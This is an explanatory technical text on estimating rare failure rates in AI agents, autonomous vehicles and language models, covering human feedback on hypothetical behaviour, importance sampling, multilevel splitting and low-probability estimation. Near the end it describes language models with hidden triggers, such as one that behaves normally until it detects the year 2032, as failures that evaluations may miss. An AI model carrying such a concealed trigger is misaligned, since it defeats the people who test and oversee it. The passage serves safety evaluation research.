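A person can often recognise a dangerous situation without having to cause it. In *ReQueST*, a method from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe how it works. The program first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, using random behaviour or safe demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate four kinds of behaviour:

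- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour that the reward model rates highly, perhaps by mistake
- behaviour that the reward model rates poorly and that may be unsafe
- behaviour unlike anything generated so far

A person scores each step, and the program trains the reward model on the scores. An agent starts work only after this training, and it plans its actions to score well.

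In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap in the final test once it had enough feedback, while agents trained by older methods entered it roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The feedback in these tests came from simulated users who gave correct scores, not from people.

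The method can only show people dangers that the model of the environment contains. The scores measure how bad a situation would be but not how often it would occur, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate has to get the probabilities from the model.

Experts can also judge actions in real cases. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, suggest asking clinicians what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Simply adding the answers to the log as new records can bias the estimate. Suppose two types of patient are equally common, and the first always has an outcome of 1 and the second an outcome of 0, whatever the treatment. The true average is then 0.5. The log has one patient of each type, and an expert correctly says that the first patient would also have had an outcome of 1 under another treatment.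 Adding this answer as a third record makes the first type look twice as common as the second, which raises the estimate to 2/3.

Tang and Wiens instead split each original record's weight between the real outcome and the experts' answers. If experts have judged every alternative and all the weights are equal, the estimate for one record is

sum over a of t(a|x) × (the observed or annotated outcome of a)

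The estimate is unbiased if the annotations are right on average. Annotation errors about actions missing from the log carry over into the estimate, as an outcome model's errors do.

In a simulation of sepsis treatment, ideal annotations cut the typical error from 0.113 to 0.013. When the annotations assumed that doctors would keep treating the patient as they do now, rather than follow the target policy, the error was 0.070, and a correction reduced it to 0.028. The simulator produced these annotations, so the test does not show how accurate real clinicians would be, especially about treatments they have never seen used.

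Annotating every alternative would also take a lot of work. The intensive-care data in the last section had 19,275 patients, about 13 decisions for each patient and 24 alternatives to each decision, so it would need about 6 million annotations. Tang and Wiens suggest collecting some of the annotations and training a model on them to fill in the rest.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. Each decision to block or allow an action became a training label for a second program, which then took over the blocking. After four hours of human oversight, the system prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would take too much human labour to scale to harder environments.

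Collecting examples takes more human labour as the agent gets safer. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 decisions and the blocking program needs 1,000 examples. At one decision a second, somebody has to watch for nearly 2,800 hours. If the agent proposes dangerous actions a tenth as often, somebody has to watch for nearly 28,000 hours.

The person also has to recognise the danger in time. As with bail decisions, blocking an action hides its outcome, so the labels record only what the person thinks is dangerous.

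Later methods make more use of each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several for robots, including RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a penalty, and HIL-SERL, which stores people's corrections as training data. Most still need an operator to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives this job to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, with a person as backup. This reduces the operator's work, but the second agent has to judge the danger itself.

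### Expanding from a known safe set

Evaluators can sometimes approach a danger gradually, measuring how close they are to it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, starts from settings known to be safe. It assumes that safety changes smoothly and tries a new setting only if earlier measurements imply it is safe.

For example, suppose a test car must be able to stop within 30 metres, and its stopping distance grows by at most 1.5 metres for each extra km/h. At 40 km/h it stops in 16 metres, so at 49 km/h it will still stop within 30. The evaluator tries 49 and the car stops in 24 metres, which makes 53 km/h safe to try. At 53 it stops in 28 metres, so the next speed to try is 54. The evaluator finds the limit without exceeding it. If the measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses confidence bounds instead, so its guarantee holds only with high probability.

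This works because stopping distance gives a warning long before a crash. Recording only whether a crash happened would have given no warning, because there were no crashes. The evaluator also needs a safe starting point and a correct limit on how fast the danger can grow. A sudden jump in the danger breaks the guarantee, as it did for the smoothness bounds in the last section.

The method can't cross an unsafe gap either. Some rotating machines vibrate dangerously at medium speeds but run smoothly at high ones. Expansion from low speeds would stop at the edge of the dangerous range and never reach the safe speeds above it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its learner finds a near-optimal policy, but the proof assumes a starting set of safe policies and an unbroken path from that set to the better ones.

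Other recent methods keep the agent inside a safe set without trying to expand it. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) collects data only with a policy confined to safe states. In simple environments, designers can list the unsafe actions by hand, but in complex ones this is impractical, so they train the policy to imitate an existing controller. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) lets an agent choose only among controller settings that keep the system safe. Even random choices stayed safe in its tests, although they performed worse than more purposeful ones. These methods are useful for training, but they produce no evidence about what happens outside the safe set.

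### Choosing a method

Whether trying the action is an option depends on how much harm a failure does. Suppose a bank loses $1,000 on each default. It can lend to applicants it now refuses until about 100 of them default, which would measure their default rate to within about 10% and cost about $100,000. Measuring a death rate that precisely would take about 100 deaths, which no hospital could accept.

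| Cost of a failure | Good model of the danger | Poor model, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Low and easy to repair | Design a precise behaviour policy in the model, then run it | Try the action in a small share of cases, as Wan and colleagues do |
| High but bearable | Use SaVeR or SCOPE, and also stop after a fixed number of failures | Expand from a safe set if a measurement gives early warning; otherwise have a person block dangerous actions |
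| Unacceptable even once | Ask people about hypothetical behaviour, and combine their answers with the model's probabilities | Keep avoiding the action, use expert annotations only as a guide, and report the widest range the evidence allows |

The model must be accurate in the unsafe region, where there are few or no records to check it against. An evaluator can test it on safe cases near the edge of that region that were not used to build it, such as the car's stopping distance at 53 km/h. If its predictions get worse towards the edge, the evaluator should treat the model as poor. Even if they stay accurate, the model may miss a sudden change beyond the last safe test, so for a catastrophic action the evaluator also needs an independent reason to trust the model, such as well-understood physics.

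## Finding and weighing rare failures in simulation

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so an evaluator can cause as many as computing time allows. But a policy that fails once in a million trials on the road also fails about once in a million trials in an accurate simulator, so the evaluator still has to wait for failures. Simulation becomes much more useful when the evaluator makes dangerous conditions common and then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change.

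### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An engineer who wants to fix a car can start by finding any failure, but a regulator who has to approve the car needs an estimate of the probability of failure. A method that is good at finding failures may be of little help in estimating that probability.

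*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) searched scenario types from a Chinese database of reconstructed crashes for cases that Baidu's Apollo driving software handled badly. The search covered 97% of the crash scenarios and 92% of the near-crash ones. These figures show how thorough the search was, but how often Apollo would crash also depends on how often each scenario occurs on the road. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that search methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave others unexplored.

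### Importance sampling and the failures it misses

Suppose a car fails only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at night. This happens in one trial out of 100,000, and the car then hits the pedestrian 10% of the time, so p is one in a million. An evaluator who knows about the danger can put it into half of 1,000 simulated trials and leave the other 500 to chance. About 50 failures will appear. The evaluator multiplies each by its importance weight:

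w = 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002

The estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million. All the failures have the same weight, so the relative error is the same as for counting 50 failures in 1,000 trials, about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 50 million trials to reach the same precision. Statisticians call the altered mix of conditions the *proposal distribution*.

Suppose the car also has a second fault that nobody knows about, which causes a crash in 9 out of every million trials of ordinary driving. The true failure rate is then 1 in 100,000. The 500 ordinary trials have a 99.6% chance of missing the second fault. If they do, the evaluator will still report a rate of about one in a million, give or take 14%, when the true rate is ten times that.

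The method is still unbiased. About one test in 220 will hit the second fault in an ordinary trial, where the weight is about 2, and the estimate will jump to 1 in 500. These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates, but that doesn't help someone who runs the test once. Repeating the test hardly helps either, because there is a 96% chance that ten repetitions will all miss the fault and agree with one another. The average weight can be used to detect missing actions in off-policy evaluation, but it can't be used to detect the missed fault here because it is about 1 whether or not that fault exists.

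The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the rate of failures from unknown faults. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary trials without a failure show only that such faults cause fewer than 6 failures per 1,000 trials, a limit 6,000 times the estimate. Ruling out a second fault at the level of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 ordinary trials, no matter how efficiently the evaluator samples the known danger.

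Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this kind of error can go unnoticed. In their example, a system fails if a random disturbance is either very high or very low, and the evaluator centres the proposal distribution on the high failures. Unless the number of trials is enormous, the estimate is close to the probability of the high failures alone, and the error calculated from the samples looks small. So sampling around the most likely failure is not enough if other failures lie elsewhere.

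Their remedy is to estimate an upper bound. They assume that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails. If a car hits a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, for example, it would also hit one who steps out 8 metres ahead. It follows that if the policy survives a condition, it also survives all milder ones. The method treats any condition not shown to be safe in this way as a possible failure. With little data the bound is too high, but a misjudged failure region can't make it too low. The assumption doesn't hold for systems like the rotating machines in the last section, which vibrate dangerously only at medium speeds.

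### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An evaluator often doesn't know which conditions are dangerous for a learned policy, and a good policy fails too rarely to reveal them. But an agent that now almost never fails has usually failed many times while learning. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used those training failures in an early answer to the paradox.

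They trained a neural network to predict the probability f(x) that an agent will fail from a starting condition x. The training data came from earlier versions of the agent, and each record included how far training had progressed and how much random noise the program had added to the agent's actions. In one test, x was the shape of a track, and the agent failed if the simulated car it drove hit a wall. In the other, x was the starting pose of a simulated humanoid, and the agent failed if the humanoid fell. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for as many episodes as it had trained on would therefore produce only about three falls, far too few to train a predictor.

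The predictor then guides the choice of starting conditions. If d(x) is the probability of x under ordinary conditions, Uesato and colleagues show that the proposal with the lowest variance is

q(x) proportional to d(x) × √f(x)

If one start is 100 times as likely as another to lead to failure, it should appear ten times as often, relative to its ordinary frequency. The square root arises because the variance depends on the sum of d(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starts, which is smallest for this q. Scaling each start's ordinary frequency by f(x) instead of its square root would produce more failures, but if every start had some chance of failing, the estimate would be no more precise than plain sampling, because the weights would vary too much.

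Drawing from this proposal takes little computation. The program draws an ordinary start, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only from the starts it keeps. To find a single failure, the program draws 1,000 starts for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid and runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted danger.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
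| To find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The median speed-up in finding failures was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. In computing time, including training the predictor, the speed-ups were 27 and 61 times. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the truth. The predictor reduced that number by factors of 14 and 34. This gain is much smaller because a search can stop at the first failure, while an accurate estimate has to include every common kind of failure.

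The predictor also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Choosing the version with the most training would not have worked either, because it was not the safest.

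The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Suppose f is the product of two factors, the difficulty of the start and the weakness of the agent. The program can learn the first factor from weak agents, and an error in the second doesn't matter because it changes all the values of f by the same proportion. But if the finished agent fails in a new way, the predictor may rate the starts that cause those failures as safe. The program will then rarely run them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

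Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk in the humanoid test with a predictor that raises its estimate for starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running plain sampling alongside the method, which at most doubles the number of episodes. Their strongest evidence is a comparison with the true failure rates, which they measured with 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. For a policy that fails once in 100 million episodes, a comparable check would take about 18 billion episodes. An evaluator would therefore have to rely on the assumption when failures are that rare, which is when the method is most needed.

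### Moving towards failure in steps

Uesato and colleagues needed weaker agents partly because their programs recorded only whether a run failed. If the simulator also records how close each run came to failure, the evaluator can start with ordinary runs and work towards failures.

The *cross-entropy method* does this by moving the proposal distribution. Suppose gusts from the left follow a normal distribution, and a drone crashes on landing if the gust is more than 4 standard deviations above average. This happens once in 31,600 landings. The program isn't given this limit, but it can measure how far the drone tilts.

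1. It simulates ordinary landings and keeps the 10% with the most tilt. Their average gust is about 1.8 standard deviations, so it centres the next proposal there.
2. In the second round, the worst 10% have gusts above 3.0. After weighting them back to ordinary conditions, their average is 3.3, which becomes the new centre.
3. In the third round, about a quarter of the landings are crashes. Their weighted average is 4.2, and the program centres the final proposal there.

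About 59% of landings now end in a crash. A thousand more landings give the crash rate with a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 7 million landings to reach the same error.

If gusts from the right above 3.6 standard deviations also cause crashes, the true rate is 1 in 5,200. But if the program measures tilt in only one direction, its proposal will almost never produce a strong gust from the right, and the estimate will stay near 1 in 31,600.

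Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, tested an improved cross-entropy method on a problem with three separate failure regions, one of them easy to miss. In the hardest version, 50 repeated estimates varied by only 7%, but their average was 24% from the true value because the method tended to miss that region. Allowing the proposal distribution more separate peaks made the error larger. Their own method starts with a proposal distribution that includes many extreme conditions and narrows it gradually. This reduced the error to 8%, although the spread rose to 15%. Comparing the two methods only by how closely their repeated estimates agreed would therefore favor the less accurate one.

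*Adaptive multilevel splitting* keeps ordinary conditions but gives more simulation time to runs that approach failure. According to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), splitting methods date from the 1950s. They write a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a collision means that the gap between a car and a pedestrian falls to zero, then

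P(collision) = P(gap < 5 m) × P(gap < 2 m, given gap < 5 m) × … × P(gap = 0, given the previous step)

The program starts with, say, 1,000 runs and discards the 90% with the largest gaps. It copies the remaining runs until there are 1,000 again, then simulates each copy from a point near its closest approach, keeping only new runs that come at least as close. It repeats this process, setting each cutoff from the results. If it reaches a collision after six steps of 10% each, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the runs at each step were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 19 million runs to match that.

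*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied splitting to driverless cars, and *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applied it to violations of traffic rules. According to the second paper, splitting is sure to converge on the right answer as the number of runs grows without limit, while adaptive importance sampling is not. With a limited number of runs, though, splitting can also miss failures, because the copies resemble one another and the program discards any run that looks safe early on. For example, if a car's software freezes without warning on an empty road, the distance to the nearest pedestrian does not indicate the danger until it is too late.

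### Simulated traffic that tests the car

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other vehicles in a simulation to test a driverless car. Most of the time, these vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for the difference between how often these manoeuvres occur in the simulation and in normal traffic.

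This network has to learn from traffic in which almost nothing dangerous happens, the problem that Liu and Feng described. Feng and colleagues therefore remove the uneventful moments from the training data and join up the rest, which is why they call the method *dense*. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

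On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.000016% of ordinary 400-metre drives and in 0.32% of drives among the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test. Estimating the rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took an average of 91,000 drives among the trained traffic, compared with 190 million ordinary drives. Because the crashes had unequal weights, the number of drives fell by a factor of 2,100 rather than 20,000. With equal weights, about 9,400 drives would have been enough.

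One variant of the method, in which the network learned only from data produced by its own latest version, underestimated the crash rate. Crashes had become more common during training, which looked like progress. Feng and colleagues avoided the underestimate by collecting the training data with a fixed policy that kept trying a range of manoeuvres.

The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware, a free driving system, on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. After 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, the estimates reached a precision that would otherwise have taken more than 20 million drives on each.

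The same research group has since turned this approach into a proposed safety test for outside evaluators. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results for a newer version of Autoware. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, Autoware had an estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. It also passed only 6 of 14 tests of specific skills. When a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs.

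The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. In one small roundabout, the car sometimes replanned its path around a merging vehicle and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position, and the developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

But Autoware's crash rate is easy to measure because it is so high. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The result does not show that the test would work as well on a car that rarely crashes.

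For such a car, the choice of manoeuvres matters more. Liu and colleagues rank each manoeuvre by its probability in ordinary traffic multiplied by the probability that it would cause a crash. They can't see inside the car's software, so they estimate the second probability with a model of a human driver. If a driverless car fails in a situation that a person would handle easily, the test may give that situation no extra weight, so the failure will appear about as rarely as in ordinary traffic. Uesato and colleagues' method has the same weakness, with the weaker agent in place of the human driver.

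### A precise estimate of the wrong world

More simulation reduces sampling error but not errors in the simulator. In the example of the pedestrian and the van, the failure rate is q × r, where q is how often the danger arises and r is how often the car then fails. The evaluator has to supply q. If the evaluator assumes that pedestrians step out once in 100,000 trials but the real rate is once in 20,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, even after a billion simulated trials.

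An evaluator can often measure q from field data that contains no failures. Recordings of ordinary traffic show how often people step out from behind vans, whether or not a car hits them. Ten million recorded trials would contain about 100 cases, enough to measure q to within about 10%. The evaluator can measure r on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. If the car hits the dummy 10% of the time, about 900 runs would measure r to within about 10% as well. Both measurements are feasible because neither event is as rare as the failure itself. However, they cover only dangers that the evaluator has thought of.

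In Liu and colleagues' simulation of human traffic, drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in police data from Michigan. The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of such errors to make the mix of crashes match real statistics. This makes the close agreement in crash rates weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic. A stronger check would use data that played no part in the adjustment, such as crashes in another city.

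Even if the simulated drivers matched normal human driving perfectly, they might not react as people would to a car that brakes or stops in unusual ways. The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so it couldn't reveal crashes caused by failing to detect them. It covered only daytime driving in dry weather. Liu and colleagues call the gap between simulation and reality one of the most significant challenges for their method.

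Track tests close part of that gap, because a real car driving among virtual vehicles has real brakes and tyres. The traffic around it is still simulated, however. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla against a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but ten passes are too few to rule out even a high failure rate.

Records from actual use can show that a simulated estimate is far too low, whether because of a wrong input or a fault that the test missed. If the simulator's estimate of one in a million is right, 300,000 real trials will produce 0.3 failures on average, and there is only a 0.4% chance of three or more. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the average is 3, and the chance of three or more is 58%. Three or more failures would therefore be strong evidence against the simulator. If there are no failures, we can conclude only that the rate is probably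 below 1 in 100,000, and the claim of one in a million still depends on the simulator.

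## Rare language-model failures caused by unusual inputs

Evaluators can run a language model on any text, so they don't need a simulator. But the number of possible texts is practically unlimited, and a well-trained model fails on very few of them, so evaluators have to estimate a failure rate too low to measure with a random test of feasible size.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem *low probability estimation*. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. The evaluator has a model M, a precisely specified distribution D of inputs, and a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether it is harmful. The aim is to estimate

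p = the probability that M(x) has the property when x is a random input from D

The model always gives the same output for the same input, so only the choice of input is random. Deployed models usually generate answers with some randomness, so they can also fail on one in thousands of answers to the same prompt. Measuring those failures requires other methods.

### A small problem with known answers

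A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It converts the input tokens into lists of numbers called *activations* and transforms these in a series of layers. It uses the last activation to calculate a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the model outputs a single token, the one with the highest logit, and this counts as a "failure" if it is a particular target token. The targets are harmless stand-ins for dangerous outputs.

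The tests used small transformers, the standard design for language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words and Spanish text. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 targets per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. Even the most common targets would appear less than once on average in a set of that many random inputs, and the rarest would appear in about one such set out of 15,000.

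### Searching for inputs that fail

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They make inputs that favour the target more common, then reweight the results.

*Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit. If a token normally has probability d at some position and its estimated effect on the logit is s, the method makes its new probability proportional to

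d × exp(s/T)

A lower value of the setting T favours helpful tokens more strongly.

Suppose the target output appears only if four positions each hold a certain token, which each does independently 1% of the time. The target's probability p is then 10⁻⁸. If ITGIS raises all four token probabilities to 50%, one sampled input in 16 will produce a failure, and each failure will have an importance weight of (0.01/0.5)⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A sample of 65,536 runs will produce about 4,100 failures and estimate p with a relative error of about 1.5%.

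ITGIS chooses the token at each position separately, so it does badly when tokens matter only in combination. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) starts from a whole input and repeatedly proposes changes to it. It accepts or rejects each change so that inputs with a high target logit turn up more often, which lets it keep tokens that work together.

Both methods need a logit that rises as the input gets closer to failure. If the four tokens in the example have no effect unless all four are present, the gradient gives no guidance, so ITGIS does no better than plain sampling and will almost certainly estimate zero.

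### Extrapolating from inputs that do not fail

Wu and Hilton's other methods, which they call *activation extrapolation*, run the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolate from what happens inside it. The simplest, a baseline, records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit, fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would close. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, the gap has to fall 6 standard deviations below its average to close, which happens about once in a billion inputs. But if the real tail is heavier, and the chance of closing the gap matches a normal distribution's at 5.5 standard deviations, the true rate is 19 times higher. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no failures at either rate, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

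*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) uses more of the information in the activations:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the last activation for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called *whitening*.
3. Find the shortest vector that would make the model output the target.
4. Split each activation into a part *a* along that vector and a remainder *b*.
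5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, and calculate the share of combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

The last step turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones. With 65,536 inputs that makes 4.3 billion, as many as Wu and Hilton used to measure the true probabilities. The program doesn't have to check each one, because for a given *b*, every logit changes linearly with *a*. The target therefore has the highest logit over a single interval of *a*, and the program only has to count the values in that interval.

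This works if *a* and *b* are independent, because any *a* could have occurred with any *b*. Suppose the model outputs the target only when *a* is unusually high and *b* is of a certain kind. Each condition holds for 10 of the 65,536 sampled inputs, but no input meets both. Plain sampling then gives an estimate of zero, while QLD gives 10 × 10/2³², or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

If the same sort of text tends to cause both a high *a* and the dangerous *b*, the true failure rate is higher than QLD's estimate. The sample contains only ten inputs with a high *a*, and none of them had the dangerous *b*. By the equation behind the rule of three, up to 26% of such inputs could have it. The sample is therefore consistent with a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1,700 times QLD's estimate. Whitening does not rule out this dependence, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in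 the tails. A larger sample would make QLD's estimate more stable, but the estimate would converge to the wrong number if *a* and *b* are not independent.

In Wu and Hilton's ranking, importance sampling came first, QLD second and the normal distribution third, and all of them beat plain sampling.

### After training has removed the failures that a search can find

Importance sampling needs at least one failing input, and those become harder to find as developers fix the model. Suppose a model has 100 equally likely triggers and a search can find 90 of them. An estimate based on that search will be 10% too low. If the developers then train away the 90 failures, the same search will find none of the ten triggers that remain. The model is ten times safer, but the estimate is zero, so its error has grown from 10% to 100% of the true rate. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk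 in Neural Networks* raises the more general objection that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly enough.

The main advantage of extrapolation is that it doesn't require finding an input that makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 seemingly random bits. Suppose a model fails only when the SHA-256 value of its input equals one particular string. No known search could find such an input, but anyone who could read this rule from the model's internals would know that a random input has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of triggering it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, gives the more practical example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that methods that look inside the model are more promising than those that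 observe only its behaviour.

However, QLD and the normal distribution would probably miss both of these dangers. They extrapolate from the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and a well-hidden trigger may not show up in those activations. The argument supports looking for better ways to read a model's internals, but it doesn't show that the existing ones solve the problem.

### Splitting in activation space

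*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same kinds of models and inputs, and added a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. The method's score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target has the highest logit when the score reaches zero.

The program starts with 2,000 activations, discards the 60% with the lowest scores and copies the others until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in 900 small random steps that pull it towards typical activations, and rejects any step that would take the score below the current cutoff. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Text is hard to search this way because a token can't change by a small amount.

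The program needs a formula for how common each activation is. Parulekar and Liu use Student's t-distribution, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are. In a test on 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, the choice made an enormous difference:

| Assumed tail | Targets whose estimate was at least 1,000 times too low |
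|---|---|
| Very heavy (3 degrees of freedom) | 0% |
| Heavy (5, the setting used in the main tests) | 8% |
| Moderate (10) | 50% |
| Normal distribution | 92% |

The choice hardly mattered on two other input distributions, so an evaluator who had tested the method only on those could have picked the normal distribution without noticing a problem.

Repeated runs don't reveal such errors either, because runs can agree closely and still be inaccurate, as with the cross-entropy method in the last section. Five runs for the same target typically differed by about 25% or less, while the size of the error typically varied between targets by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. The method can also reach activations that no actual text would produce and count them as failures.

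Of the two extrapolation methods in the main comparison, QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from target to target, and it took 300 to 400 times as long to run. ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets because they found no failing input.

### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

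Zeros are awkward to score. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and e is the estimate, this is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is right and infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Evaluators of a real model couldn't do this, because they wouldn't know the true probabilities of rare events.

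Parulekar and Liu left out the adjustment and corrected an error in the published code for QLD. QLD then did better on average than ITGIS and MHIS. The adjustment, which can help a method that returns zeros, and the error therefore both seem to have contributed to the original ranking.

Their own scoring rule, the *shifted-power Bregman loss*, gives zero estimates a large but finite penalty. It is

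p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to e

The integral adds up a penalty for every probability t between the truth and the estimate. A higher α increases the penalty at low values of t, which penalises underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes the loss for a given relative error about the same for rare and very rare events, unless γ is above zero, which gives the rarest events more weight. The rule is the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2 and ε = γ = 0.

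Without the small correction from ε, and with γ at zero, the losses are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |

At α = 1.5, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor carry equal penalties. At α = 3, the penalty for underestimating by a factor of 1,000 is a million times the penalty for overestimating by that factor.

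Parulekar and Liu's results, averaged over the eight input distributions, show how much depends on this choice. Lower is better.

| Loss and model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
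| α = 2, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting has the lowest loss or nearly ties for it. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lowest loss on all three models because it tends to overestimate. The huge losses for MHIS and ITGIS are partly due to the value of ε. At α = 2, an estimate of zero for a target with a probability of 10⁻⁸ gives a loss of about 30,000, and a larger ε would reduce that. Changing ε over a wide range barely changed how QLD and splitting ranked against each other.

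The table also shows that QLD is not reliably cautious. At α = 2, overestimating a probability a billionfold gives a loss of only about 20. QLD's average losses of 2,017 and 857 must therefore come from severe underestimates, and at least 90% of each total comes from the hexadecimal inputs. An evaluator who chose QLD expecting it to overestimate would have severely underestimated the probabilities of some of those targets.

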